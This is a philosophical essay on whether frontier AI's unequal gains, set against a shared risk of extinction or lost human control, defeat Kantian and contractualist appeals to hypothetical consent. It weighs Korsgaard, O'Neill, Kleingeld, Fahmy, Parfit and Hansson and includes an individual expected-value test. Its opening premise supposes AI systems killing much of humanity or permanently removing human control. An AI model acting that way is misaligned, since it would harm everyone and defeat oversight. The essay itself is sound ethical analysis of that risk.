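# Unequal gains and shared catastrophic risk from frontier AI: does the mismatch defeat hypothetical consent?

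## The objection and the ideas it rests on

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. If that work goes well, it could make some people, companies and countries very rich. It also carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance that AI kills a large part of humanity, or all of it (extinction risk), or permanently removes human control. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) illustrate how differently the gains and the risk can be distributed, using the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She has no part in building a machine far more capable than any human, and nobody has asked for her agreement, but she bears her share of the risk.

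They argue that fairness requires that she also get a commensurate share of the benefits if things turn out well. This is a mild conclusion, addressed to anyone who gives fairness some weight and offered as one desirable feature of AI policy among many. They also give a generalised version, the Risk Compensation Principle, for other dangerous activities. They do not argue that building the machine would wrong her if she received no benefits. A Kantian objector goes further, holding that she could not agree to run such a risk on such terms, so nobody can justify imposing it by appealing to what she would consent to. It is hard to tell how much of this objection depends on the uneven gains and how much on the fact that nobody asked her.

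### Who bears the risk, who gains and who decides

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts the people a risky decision concerns into three roles, which he calls "distinct but compatible". For frontier AI, an exposed person is anyone who would suffer if the catastrophe happened, whether or not they use, own or have heard of AI. A beneficiary is anyone who gains if development goes well, through ownership, nationality, use or lower prices. A decision-maker is any person or body that chooses whether to take the risk.

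One person can have several roles, and the chief executive of a leading AI company has all three. A shareholder in an AI company is an exposed person and a beneficiary, but is a decision-maker only if the stake is large enough to sway the board. A pension saver with a few shares does not have that much influence. Someone who uses a chatbot every day to draft letters is also a beneficiary, though she gains less. She decides only whether to keep her subscription, and cancelling it would not change her exposure. The girl is only an exposed person for now, but she might become a beneficiary later, for example if cheaper medicine reaches her village. A person's access probability is the chance that the main benefits reach that person if development succeeds.

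Philosophers who write about risk often use cases where theyield of benefits and the burden of risk fall on more clearly separate groups. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) concentrates on activities where one group takes all the benefits and another gets only the risk, such as air travel over people who never fly. With AI, the people who benefit also bear the risk. The girl therefore cannot complain that the shareholders are gambling with her life and not their own, but she can complain that she runs the same risk as they do for much less benefit.

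She also can't escape the risk of extinction, insure against it or be compensated if it happens. A villager who dislikes living under a flight path can move, at some cost, but nowhere on Earth is out of reach of an extinction. Insurance works because many policyholders who suffer no loss pay for the few who do, and if everyone dies at once, nobody is left to pay or collect. Bostrom and colleagues mention that compensation ordinarily fails when the victim is dead or when the perpetrator lacks the funds or insurance cover, and extinction combines both problems. A smaller catastrophe would leave survivors with claims, but *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, warns that the costs to others could exceed what developers can pay.

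This matters because defences of risky activities often rely heavily on compensation. In one of Endörfer's cases, borrowed from the philosopher Rahul Kumar, an Amish farmer called Jeb loses his left arm to falling aircraft debris. Kumar defends commercial aviation on the condition that airlines take due care and that anyone injured by the debris has a claim to compensation. AI developers could take due care, but they could not compensate the victims of extinction. The girl could receive a payment only before the catastrophe, or in futures where it never happens, so no payment could reach her after the catastrophe had harmed her.

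### What consent could mean here

The objection takes its name from Immanuel Kant's formula of humanity, which commands us to treat the humanity in every person "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". The formula still allows people to use one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a passenger, who may use a taxi driver for transport by behaving in a way the driver could rationally consent to, such as paying the agreed fare. *Treating Persons as Means*, in the same encyclopedia, discusses at length Kant's own example of what the formula forbids, a borrower who promises to repay a loan but does not intend to. The lender, Kant writes, "cannot possibly agree to my way of behaving toward him".

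The words "could" and "cannot" in these examples are slippery, and it helps to separate three things that people mean by consent.

Actual consent is agreement that a person really gives, as when a patient signs a form before an operation. If she refuses, the surgeon does not operate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that one patient who knows no medicine can veto some treatments against the will of many expert physicians.

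Possible consent is agreement that a person is able to give or withhold, whatever they would choose. A repairer who honestly explains what is wrong with a refrigerator and what the repair will cost leaves the customer free to say no. A dishonest repairer takes that freedom away, even if the customer says yes, because she does not know what she is agreeing to. A mugger also takes it away, because his victim understands the situation but cannot stop him by refusing.

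Hypothetical consent is agreement that a person would give, or would have sufficient reason to give, if asked under stated conditions. Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) opens with the standard case of an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion. She cannot agree to it, but perhaps the doctors may proceed anyway because she would have agreed had she been awake.

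The girl in Azerbaijan has not actually consented. She also lacks possible consent, because she does not know what is happening, like the owner of the refrigerator, and could not stop it by refusing, like the victim of the mugging. If someone told her about AI, she would still be unable to stop it, as are most adults who read the news every day and most small shareholders. Anyone who wants to justify the risk to her by consent can therefore appeal only to hypothetical consent.

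The appeal to hypothetical consent responds to a real problem with requiring actual consent. If every risk required actual consent, each resident of a town could veto everyone else's driving, and the residents would block one another until nobody could do anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes this problem and how contract theorists turned instead to a hypothetical version, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it. The entry has reservations about this version too, because people who face real risks usually know a good deal about who they are, and imagining that away seems to add little to what anyone could work out without the exercise.

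What someone would agree to also depends on when the risk is judged. Judging it ex ante means considering each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, while judging it ex post means considering how each person actually fares. In the aviation example, ten million people live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being hit. Ex ante, each person bears a tiny burden that the benefits of flying easily outweigh. Ex post, we should expect about ten people to be severely injured, and any of them can object on the basis of the whole injury, however unlikely it was beforehand.

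Extinction would kill everyone or not happen at all, so unless it is close to certain, one cannot predict that there will be any victims. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable only if the probability of at least one victim is near one, and he allows that below this threshold even people who judge ex post might discount a harm by its unlikelihood. The ex post complaint that is so powerful against aviation therefore does not carry over directly to extinction, but it applies better to the gains from AI. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the main benefits will reach one in ten of a billion poor people and that nobody knows which ones. All of them have a stake in success ex ante, but if development succeeds, 900 million of them will, ex post, have run the risk and missed those benefits.

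### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place the objection runs as follows.

1. Anyone who imposes a grave risk on a person without her actual consent needs at least her hypothetical consent.
2. A person has reason to agree only if the terms give her an adequate share of the gains.
3. Frontier AI gives many exposed people no adequate share.
4. So the appeal to hypothetical consent fails to justify the risk to those people.

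Premises 1 and 2 are philosophical. They connect only if hypothetical consent in premise 1 means agreement that the person would have sufficient reason to give. People sometimes accept terrible deals, so predicting that the girl would accept this one would not show that she had reason to.

That reading raises a doubt about premise 1. In Enoch's statement of it, if hypothetical consent makes an act permissible, and the person would consent because of certain underlying reasons, then those reasons make the act permissible by themselves and the consent is only a by-product. Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can still matter in some cases. For example, if a Christian Scientist would refuse a transfusion on religious grounds, her doctor has a reason to respect that refusal even while thinking the doctrine false, because the commitment is hers. Where only the quality of the terms is at issue, though,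 the doubt seems to me to reduce premise 1 to the demand that the terms be good enough for each exposed person, which is close to the objection itself. The objector can probably accept that, but a utilitarian who adds up expected benefits across everybody will reject the premise in either form.

Premise 2 has support from outside Kant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk suggests that people may sometimes expose someone to a risk when it belongs to a fair social arrangement from which she benefits too. Driving is the model case, because drivers endanger one another to a similar degree (reciprocal risk) and each gets to use the roads in exchange. The girl, by contrast, imposes no comparable risk on an AI company.

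The word "adequate" is ambiguous. It could mean that her gains outweigh the risk to her, however large the shareholder's fortune, or that her share is fair compared with what others, including the shareholder, get for running the same risk. The "only if" is also too strong, since people have reasons besides their own advantage. A mother might accept a risk for her children, and the girl might accept one for the sake of strangers whom a new medicine would save. Perhaps the objector should make the weaker and more plausible claim that nobody else may take her generosity for granted.

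Premise 3 is factual, apart from the standard implied by "adequate", and it is partly a forecast. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a structured survey of expert opinion) with 272 participants, lists "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" as a risk, but that does not establish that it will happen. Bostrom and colleagues expect extreme concentration of wealth to be more likely during a transition to superintelligent AI than in ordinary times, partly because machines that replace labour would shift income towards the owners of capital, but they decline to claim that it is likely.

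Step 4 covers only the people whom premise 3 describes, so the shareholder may have every reason to agree. That agreement would be of little help to a decision-maker who owes a justification to each person separately, because a developer cannot expose the shareholders to the extinction risk without also exposing the girl.

### "I was not asked" and "the terms are bad for me"

The girl could complain that she was not asked or that the terms are bad for her, and people often confuse the two complaints. *From Principles to Rules* separates them in its list of reasons why policymakers should not leave frontier AI to industry self-regulation. One reason is that developers impose harms on others, and another is that democratic governments ought to have a say in a technology that may transform society.

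Each complaint can arise without the other. If a company shared its gains equally with everyone on Earth but consulted nobody, the terms might be excellent, but people could still complain that they weren't asked. *Treating Persons as Means* describes the reverse case, in which a rich man offers a poor mother good schools for her children if she will serve as his personal slave. He asks her, she understands the offer, and she may well say yes, but many people think he still wrongs her.

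Enoch distinguishes two sides of autonomy, sovereignty and nonalienation, and hypothetical consent helps only with complaints about the second. Sovereignty concerns a person's say over what is theirs to decide. Enoch imagines his daughter holding on to the salt at dinner out of concern for his health. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but the salt on his food is his to decide about, and if he insists, it makes no difference what he would have chosen under better conditions. Similarly, he mentions a colleague who would gladly lend a book if asked but would resent anyone who took it without asking. Nonalienation is the concern that a person's life should go in accordance with her own deep commitments, and what she would have agreed to can count for a good deal here.

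"I was not asked" is a complaint about sovereignty. Enoch thinks sovereignty is central in politics, because a dictatorship that happened to suit everyone's deepest commitments would still be a dictatorship. He concludes that theories which rest political authority on hypothetical consent are hopeless. If imposing a risk on all of humanity is like governing people, his conclusion threatens premise 1 from the opposite side, because hypothetical consent would not be enough, however generous the terms.

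The complaint that "the terms are bad for me" fits nonalienation less closely. A transfusion would save the Christian Scientist's life, which most people would consider very good terms, but it would still go against who she is. Someone whose religion forbade making thinking machines could object to frontier AI in the same way, even if she received a large share of the gains. Most people exposed to the risk hold no such view, and their complaint about the terms is about what they stand to gain and lose.

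Uneven gains bear directly on the complaint about terms and hardly at all on the complaint about not being asked. A shareholder without a vote was not asked either, and her dividends do not change that. She differs from the girl in getting better terms, and a decision-maker could in principle improve the girl's terms without consulting anyone.

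## What Kantian consent tests say about a gamble whose gains go to others

If uneven gains bear only on the complaint about terms, it matters which complaint Kant's formula supports, and Kantians disagree about that. Their main evidence is the false-promise passage in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant writes that the lender cannot agree to the borrower's behaviour and cannot "himself contain the end of this action". *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* finds two conditions here: the lender must be able to consent to what the borrower does to him, and he must be able to hold the borrower's end as his own.

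Suppose that imposing a risk on people can count as using them even if, like the girl in Azerbaijan, they contribute nothing to building an AI system. Would a developer then be using her merely as a means, and would a larger share of the gains change the answer?

### Could an excluded person share the developer's end?

The answer depends heavily on how one describes the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a borrower who falsely promises to repay a loan might ultimately be trying to cure cancer, an end the lender could share. But the lender cannot share the borrower's proximate end, the thing he aims to bring about directly by using the lender, which is to get the money and never pay it back.

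A developer's end might be profit, national advantage or curing disease. Profit passes the test if "cannot share" means that sharing the end would involve a contradiction, because the girl can hope without contradiction that the shareholders get rich. The encyclopedia also discusses a more demanding version, in which a person cannot share an end if achieving it would thwart an end of her own that she is unwilling to give up. A patient who means to attend his daughter's wedding cannot share a surgeon's end of removing his heart and lungs. Similarly, a translator whose fees pay for her children's schooling could not share a company's end of earning money by replacing her. But the girl has no fees to lose, and the company's profit need not thwart anything she is trying to do.

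This is an odd result for someone exposed to a risk of death. It arises because the girl dies only if AI development goes badly wrong, whereas the lender loses his money when the false promise succeeds and the patient dies when the surgeon succeeds. If AI development goes well, she is merely left out. A test that asks whether she could will the developer's success therefore misses the risk. The objector could repair the test by including the gamble in the developer's end, so that the developer aims to get rich by a process that might kill everyone. But then we have to ask whether she would have reason to accept the gamble, and the idea of a shared end no longer helps much.

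National advantage works differently, because only one side can have it. Kerstein (2009), in *Treating Others Merely as Means*, mentions a tennis player trying to beat an opponent to win a tournament. On one interpretation of Kant, she treats the opponent merely as a means, since he can't share her end of coming first while he pursues his own. Most people would find that absurd, and a natural explanation is that both players chose to enter. A citizen of a country losing an AI race did not choose to enter it and cannot withdraw, so that explanation does not cover her. Better benefit-sharing would not solve her problem, because an advantage everybody had would no longer be an advantage. But the girl in Azerbaijan may not care which of two foreign powers is ahead, and could share the end of either.

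Almost anyone could share the end of curing disease, even someone with no chance of receiving the cures, since she can still want strangers to recover. If sharing that end were enough to pass the test, her exclusion from the gains would be irrelevant. But the same reasoning would excuse a borrower who lies to raise money for cancer research, so it makes sense to look at proximate ends. A developer's proximate end is something like training a more capable system and selling access to it, which may lead to cures but also to many other things.

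So the uneven gains change the verdict only when they change how the end is described, and developers will prefer the description that most people can share. Even a shared end would not be enough to pass a consent test. Parfit (2002), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, imagines a robber much poorer than his victim. The victim might rationally want the robber to have the money but could not rationally consent to his taking it by force. In Korsgaard's (1986) example in *The Right to Lie*, you steal an object from me that I was planning to give you. You use me as a mere means even though we both want you to have the object.

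### A real chance to refuse

Korsgaard thinks the lender cannot consent to the false promise because the borrower gives him no chance to, whether or not he would have minded. A person can assent only if she has "knowledge of what is going on and some power over the proceedings". Likewise, the lender cannot share the borrower's real end, because the false promise prevents him from choosing whether to contribute to it. On this view, it does not matter that the girl might be glad of other people's cures.

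Onora O'Neill similarly holds that people affected by a proposal can genuinely dissent only if they can "avert or modify the action by withholding consent and collaboration" (quoted in Fahmy 2022, *Never Merely as a Means*).

The company that shares its gains equally but consults nobody would fail this test, because the girl still could not avert or modify its next training run. A company that explained the risk to each person and promised to stop if anyone refused would pass, because the girl could say no, even if it offered her a hundred dollars a year and its investors a hundred thousand.

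The word "modify" does make distribution a little relevant. Anyone who can block a project can bargain over it, and the girl might hold out for a thousand dollars. Giving people a real choice would then probably lead to a fairer division, but the company would satisfy O'Neill's condition even if the girl accepted its first offer.

Korsgaard's version is difficult to apply to AI. Her test catches actions that depend "for [their] nature and efficacy" on another person's ignorance or powerlessness. A lie stops deceiving once the victim sees through it, whereas training an AI system is the same activity whether or not the girl knows about it. Kleingeld's *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’* raises this problem about organ harvesting. A person killed by a surgeon to save five patients could conceivably have agreed to it, so the nature of the act does not rule out consent, and the surgeon seems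 to pass the test. A developer might pass for the same reason. The objector can reply that frontier AI depends on people's powerlessness for its efficacy if they would stop it given the chance, but that reply relies on a prediction about what they would do. O'Neill's wording suits the objection better, because it depends only on whether they could stop it.

Parfit has a more general objection to requiring that people be able to choose. In a case he calls Earthquake, you and a stranger named Black are trapped in collapsing wreckage, and rescuers can save either Black's life or your leg. They can't let both of you decide, so if it is wrong to deny either of you the choice, they act wrongly whatever they do. Policy on frontier AI raises the same problem. A man with an incurable cancer may want development to go as fast as possible, while the girl wants it to stop, and no policy can let both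 of them decide.

A defender of O'Neill could say that stopping withholds a possible cure from the man, whereas continuing exposes the girl to danger, and that only continuing uses anyone. This distinction seems reasonable, but it relies on a difference between imposing harms and failing to provide benefits, which the possibility of refusing does not explain by itself.

A developer might also argue that it has to proceed because a more reckless rival will build the same system anyway. Korsgaard does allow some responses to wrongdoing that would be wrong in an ideal world. Using Kant's example of a murderer who comes to the door looking for his victim, she argues that the householder may lie to him, because a murderer who conceals his purpose has put himself in a "morally unprotected position". This exception may permit some acts against the reckless rival, but it is hard to see how it permits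 imposing a risk on the girl, who has not deceived or threatened anybody.

Korsgaard also discusses distribution in the same article, where she borrows from John Rawls to show how a theory could have one standard for ideal conditions and another for bad ones. Rawls's most basic principle of justice permits unequal shares only when the inequality benefits everyone, especially those who get least. Korsgaard writes that inequalities that do nothing for people at the bottom "are simply oppression". This is a direct objection to unequal gains, but it is separate from the requirement that people be able to refuse. A Kantian of this kind can object both to the unequal gains and to people's inability to refuse, but she would need two principles to do so, whereas contractualists and Hansson try to make each person's advantage a condition for imposing a risk.

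### Asking as a matter of principle

Kleingeld reaches much the same verdicts by examining the decision-maker's reasoning. On her account, someone uses another person merely as a means if she uses him for her own ends without making that use conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on his genuine actual consent. Her textual evidence includes Kant's lectures on natural law, where he says of a servant that "he must also will it".

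The phrase "as a matter of moral principle" is important, as an example from Kleingeld shows. She imagines a genocidal dictator who subjects members of a persecuted group to dangerous medical experiments that will benefit the rest of humanity. One victim, a radical utilitarian, sincerely agrees because he thinks the benefits vastly outweigh his own agony. The dictator laughs at this, since she would have used him anyway. It would be strange to say that the dictator wrongs all of her victims in this way except him, and Kleingeld concludes that his consent makes no difference because it played no part in the dictator's decision. The danger and the benefits fall on different people here too, but Kleingeld's verdict doesn't depend on that.

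On this view, if a company would have trained its system whatever the public thought, it does not help the company to find out afterwards that nearly everyone on Earth was content to take the risk. Sharing the benefits generously would not help either. Kleingeld mentions a slave master who lets his slaves rest in the hottest part of the day. He gives them something they want, but he alone decides whether they get it, so he still uses them merely as means. A company that distributed its profits equally, but at its own discretion and whatever the recipients said about the risk, would resemble him in that one respect.

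Suppose frontier AI would cure so many diseases that the girl morally ought to accept the risk. Kleingeld thinks that we sometimes have a duty to consent, but that using a person without her consent is still using her merely as a means. For example, one may not trick an egoist into contributing to a good cause, even if he ought to contribute.

The division of the gains can still affect whether consent is genuine, because people have to know what they are agreeing to. In Kant's example of the false promise, a borrower lies about who will end up with the money. A developer that won people's agreement by promising them a share it did not intend to pay would be treating them much as that borrower treats the lender. An honest offer of a tiny share would not have this defect.

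An action can fail Kleingeld's test and still be permissible. She discusses a man who resuscitates an unconscious jogger purely to become famous. He uses her merely as a means, and his reasoning is wrong, but saving her life is still permissible. Somebody could say the same of a profit-seeking company that cures diseases. But the comparison holds only if morality permits or requires building frontier AI on other grounds, as it does saving the jogger, and the girl disputes that.

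### Duties that consent does not lift

Fahmy thinks that consent tests of both kinds go wrong because they treat consent as relevant everywhere. A police officer does not need a suspect's agreement to arrest him. If you look out of the window to see whether pedestrians are wearing coats, you use them to decide how to dress, and they get no opportunity to refuse, but you have hardly wronged them. (The example comes from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil.)

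On her alternative, one person uses another merely as a means if she uses him in a way that violates a duty she owes him. Some of these duties are consent-sensitive, meaning that the person we owe them to can release us from them. For example, we may not take someone's property unless he lends it to us, or hit him unless he has agreed to a boxing match. The duty not to expose people to danger looks consent-sensitive too. If it is, a developer needs the girl to release it from that duty, and giving her a larger share of the gains would not count as her release.

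Other duties are consent-insensitive, and Fahmy argues that the duty not to kill people for one's own purposes is among them, at least when the victim is not about to lose her rational capacities anyway. Fahmy uses the legal theorist Victor Tadros's proposal that if it would be wrong for me to do something to myself for a certain goal, my consent does not make it permissible for you to do it to me for the same goal. Kant thinks we owe it to ourselves not to destroy our own capacity for morality, so on this view we cannot authorise others to destroy it either.

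This argument might condemn a gamble on extinction even if all eight billion of us agreed to it on equal terms, but Fahmy is writing about killing. A mountaineer accepts a chance of death without trying to die, and few people think she violates a duty to herself. To extend the argument to a gamble on extinction, we would have to show that risking everyone's death differs in kind from the mountaineer's risk, perhaps because it threatens every being capable of morality at once.

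On a duty-based view, unequal gains matter most directly in cases of exploitation. Fahmy cites Peter Schaber, who thinks exploiting someone wrongs them even if they agree to it. Suppose a developer offers the girl's family a small sum to accept the risk, with a real right to refuse, and they take it because they need the money for food. The offer may well pass O'Neill's test. But the developer may have taken unfair advantage of their poverty, just as the rich man does when he offers to pay for the poor mother's children to go to good schools. In this case, a better division of the gains could make a wrongful bargain fair.

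Fahmy finds this incomplete because Schaber does not say how to identify duties that survive consent. She suggests asking whether a way of treating someone denies that person's equal moral standing. A small payment need not do that, but it would if the developer offered less because it thought a villager's life counted for less than an investor's. Kant would think it servile of the girl to go along with that. Fahmy argues that nobody can waive the claim to respect, so the girl's agreement would not release the developer. On Fahmy's view, unequal gains can therefore be evidence of a wrong, but the attitude behind them is what wrongs the girl, and comparing the sums alone does not reveal that attitude.

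This account also requires us to know beforehand what people owe one another. If developers owe exposed people a fair share, withholding it while using them violates the prohibition, but we cannot learn from the prohibition whether they owe it. *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* goes further and rejects every consent reading as an interpretation of Kant. Kant believed people can use themselves merely as means, for example by being servile, so he can't have thought that consent rules out such use. If that is right, the objector cannot cite Kant's authority for these tests, although any of them might still be a good moral principle.

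### Reasons to accept a bad deal

Parfit reads the false-promise passage differently. He points out that people who say "I cannot possibly consent to that proposal" usually mean that they have decisive reasons to refuse it. He takes Kant to be appealing to the Rational Consent Principle, which forbids treating people in ways they could not rationally consent to if they knew the relevant facts. He admits that Korsgaard's reading fits the lender well, because the lender doesn't know how the borrower is treating him. But Kant then mentions attacks on people's freedom and property, and the victim of a robbery usually knows what is happening.

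In this form of hypothetical consent, the distribution of gains clearly matters. If the girl gains nothing, her own interests all weigh against the gamble, and so does her concern for her family, who also bear the risk. If the gamble could lead to a cure for an illness she has, that counts in its favor.

But her own advantage is only one source of reasons. In Earthquake, Parfit thinks you could rationally choose either to keep your leg, because that would be much better for you, or to save Black's life, because dying is so much worse than losing a leg. Black could not rationally give up her life for your leg. So saving Black is the only act to which you could both rationally consent, and it is what the rescuers should do, even if you object. If you can have sufficient reason to lose a leg for a stranger, the girl may have sufficient reason to run a risk for strangers whom AI would cure, even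 though she is excluded from the gains.

The objector might insist that nobody can rationally consent to what is bad for her. Parfit shows that, on this view, the rescuers would act wrongly whichever of you they saved, because you could not rationally agree to lose your leg and Black could not rationally agree to die. The view would also condemn both continuing with AI, which is bad for the girl, and stopping, which is bad for the man with cancer, so it gives no reason to object to continuing in particular.

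If we keep both kinds of reason, what the mismatch adds depends on whether the gamble is good for people in general, counting the risk of catastrophe along with the gains. If it is, the girl will often have sufficient reason to accept it for other people's sake, even though she gets nothing. If it is bad for people in general, a shareholder may still have sufficient reason to accept it because he stands to make a fortune. The girl has neither that reason nor an impartial one, so she could not rationally consent.

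The mismatch is therefore decisive when the gamble is bad overall, because it takes away the only reason she might have had for accepting. A utilitarian would reply that we can condemn such a gamble without appealing to the mismatch, and this is largely true. Parfit's principle could add something when the gamble is only slightly good for people in general and terrible for her. Parfit says only that we "often" have sufficient reason to choose what is impartially best, and he doubts that there are precise truths about how such reasons compare.

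The comparison with self-sacrifice also makes frontier AI look better than it should. In Parfit's most controversial example, Bridge, a runaway train is heading for five people, and the only way to stop it is to drop a bystander, White, onto the track. He argues that White could rationally give her life to save the five, and so could rationally consent to our dropping her. Her death would save people who would otherwise die, and it would put nobody else in danger. But if the girl accepted a risk of extinction for the sake of strangers, she would be gambling with those strangers' lives too, which is not obviously generous.

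What the strangers would get also matters. White might reasonably die to save five lives, but not to make five rich people richer. A thousand dollars usually does more for a poor family than for a billionaire, so an impartial person has less reason to accept the risk when the gains go mostly to people who are already rich. The distribution of gains therefore affects the girl's reasons by changing both what she would get and how much good the gains would do overall.

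Under some consent tests, the girl's own share would not count separately. Kerstein (2023), in *Notes to Treating Persons as Means*, quotes Ronald Green's suggestion that I use people merely as means when I use them in ways that they "could not also impartially accept". On Green's version, the girl may not give extra weight to being the one left out. She could object to the mismatch only on grounds that an impartial spectator would share, such as unfairness or waste.

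Troublingly, Parfit's principle can permit treating people in ways they actually refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the surgeon case again, with a healthy patient who is begging for his life. If the patient has sufficient impartial reason to die so that five others can live, the surgeon might not be using him merely as a means. Kleingeld finds no sign that Kant ever allowed killing or theft on such grounds. Fahmy calls the word "consent" somewhat misleading here, since the person whose reasons are at issue never decides anything. If the girl protested against frontier AI, a decision-maker could tell her that she had sufficient reason to accept it, and then carry on.

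Parfit partly answers this. He agrees that a rapist cannot excuse himself by claiming that his victim could have rationally consented to sex, because her actual refusal is a large part of what makes the act so bad. He therefore asks whether people could rationally have consented in advance and unconditionally, giving up the right to change their minds. You could consent in this way to losing your leg, since the loss would not be significantly worse if you later changed your mind. Death in an AI catastrophe seems similar, because it would be about as bad for the girl whether or not she had agreed to the risk. But if humans permanently lost control, part of the harm would be that people no longer had a say, so unconditional consent to that risk would be much harder to justify.

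He also accepts that dropping White onto the track may be wrong, but thinks a principle other than the ban on using people merely as means has to explain why. He offers what he calls the Harm Principle, which forbids harming people without their consent unless this is the only way to achieve some good aim and the harm is not disproportionate to it. If the principle were extended to risks, we would have to ask whether the danger is necessary, even if the gains were divided equally. If slower development would produce the same cures with less danger, exposing the girl to the greater danger is not the only way to get them. The kind of gain would still affect how much harm is proportionate, since making shareholders richer justifies less harm than curing disease.

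### Where the mismatch counts

If the gains from frontier AI became equal overnight and nothing else changed, O'Neill, Korsgaard and Kleingeld would have no reason to revise their verdicts, because people would still be unable to refuse the risk and developers would still not be asking for their consent. Equal gains would also do nothing to release anyone from Fahmy's consent-sensitive duties. They could affect a charge of exploitation, and they would change what people could rationally accept on Parfit's principle. They would affect the shared-end test only if developers' aims also changed.

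The objector therefore has a choice about the argument's second premise, that a person has reason to agree only if the terms give her an adequate share. O'Neill and Kleingeld strongly support the girl's complaint that nobody asked her, but that complaint would be just as strong if she were going to be rich. To make the mismatch itself count against her consent, the objector has to argue from her reasons, as Parfit does. But Parfit's view also supports the earlier doubt about "only if", so the objector would have to show that she lacks sufficient reason to accept the risk because the good AI would do for other people is too small, too uncertain or too dangerous to pursue in this way.

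## Theories of risk that require each exposed person to benefit

An objector who argues from the girl's reasons needs a standard for when a risk is worth running from one person's point of view. Conventional risk analysis does not provide one, because it adds up everyone's expected gains and losses and approves a project if the total is positive. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects that this lets a large enough advantage to one person justify any disadvantage to another. He describes a polluting industry in Sweden whose economic benefits to the whole population outweigh the total risk to health. The total does not show that the people who live near the plant bear the entire health risk and get a much smaller share of the benefits.

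### Weighing the gamble for one person at a time

The simplest alternative is to do the sum separately for each person. Person i has reason to accept the gamble only if

(1 − p) × G_i > p × L_i

where p is the chance of catastrophe, G_i is what the person gains if AI development succeeds, and L_i is what she loses in a catastrophe. Both are measured against how her life would go without frontier AI.

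Suppose that p is 0.1 and that a founder, an office worker and a farmer would each lose 10 in a catastrophe. If development succeeds, the founder gains 100, the office worker gains 1 and the farmer gains nothing.

| | Gain if AI succeeds | Expected gain | Expected loss | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 100 | 90 | 1 | +89 |
| Office worker | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Farmer | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
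| Total | 101 | 90.9 | 3 | +87.9 |

The total strongly favours going ahead (90.9 against 3), but two of the three people lose in expectation. Each person needs a gain of more than 1.11 to pass. If the founder gave the office worker 0.12 and the farmer 1.12, everyone would pass and he would still have almost 99. These transfers would not change the total, so the total cannot reflect the farmer's complaint.

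By the same formula, the highest chance of catastrophe that each person could accept is G_i / (G_i + L_i). This is about 9 percent for the office worker, zero for the farmer, and about 91 percent for the founder. The founder faces the same death as the others, but if he thinks only of himself, that gives him very little reason to be careful.

If Parfit is right, the farmer may have sufficient reason to run the risk for the sake of strangers, despite failing the test. Passing the test may not settle what a person has reason to do either, because the test multiplies a loss by its probability, and that needs a defence. The usual defence, as Hansson explains, is that doing so works out best in the long run. If compulsory seat belts reduce the expected number of road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about a hundred fewer people will actually die each year. But this defence fails for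 unique or very rare events. Hansson mentions nuclear war as something so extreme that no number of other decisions could average it out, and the same is true of extinction. This is a problem for both the total in the table and the individual test, since the office worker can't repeat the gamble either. She might reasonably refuse it even at odds slightly in her favour.

Writers on risk who refuse to add up risks and benefits across people often worry about danger that falls heavily on a few. In another of Hansson's cases, a factory can send a repairman to fix a gas leak, with a 90 percent chance that he dies, or release the gas and expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. Sending him minimises expected deaths (0.9 against 10), but Hansson thinks a rational decision-maker might refuse because it would be unfair to him. Nobody is in the repairman's position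 with extinction from AI, since everyone runs the same risk, but the gains go to a few people.

### Would the test forbid ordinary progress?

The main objection to the individual test is that it forbids far too much. A resident of Stockholm gains nothing from strangers driving there, but their driving makes her more likely to be hit by a car or made ill by exhaust fumes. If nobody may expose her to a risk unless the benefit to her outweighs it, she could stop all the traffic, and other people could stop almost every other technology. Hansson accepts this objection and thinks the strict test would probably make human society impossible.

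Robert Nozick pointed out that defenders of rights have no principled way to set a limit below which a risk is exempt. They think that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights, so it is hard for them to say that a sufficiently small risk of death does not. Hansson reports that people who do propose such a limit for lethal risks usually choose one in 100,000 or one in a million.

Hansson's own approach starts from everyone's right not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions. This right is defeasible, meaning that other considerations can override it. To decide when someone may override it, he looks for exchanges, such as the one between drivers.

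People can also exchange different risks. Suppose you live near a factory whose product you never use but someone else does, and she lives near another factory whose product you use. Neither factory passes the strict test for its own neighbours, but the two together may benefit you both. Hansson therefore allows a risk if it is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

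Hansson then adds that the system must be equitable. Without this condition, a society could give its dangerous jobs to a lower class whose members were only slightly better off than they would be outside society, while the upper class lived in safety and comfort. The individual test and Hansson's full rule correspond to the two meanings of an "adequate" share in the objector's argument. The test requires only that a person's gains outweigh the risk to her, while the full rule also requires that her share of the advantages be fair.

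Frontier AI looks promising under this rule in one respect, because the risk of extinction is shared more evenly than the risk of driving. But the girl in Azerbaijan must also get benefits that outweigh that risk. A developer could say that she already does, since vaccines and cheap phones reached her through a system in which people take risks with new technology, and AI is the latest part of that system.

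It is difficult to decide how much to include in the system. By this reasoning, if vaccines had done her enough good, she would have to accept almost any unrelated danger. But if every new technology had to benefit her by itself, we would be back at the strict test. Hansson calls his rule preliminary and says it needs further specification. A reasonable way to apply it is to compare the whole system with and without frontier AI, and then ask what could make up for any loss to her. In the factory case, the loss is a very small health risk, which the products of a distant factory can easily make up for. It is hard to think of anything people elsewhere do for the girl that would make up for a 10 percent chance of extinction, but cheaper medicine might make up for a one-in-a-billion chance.

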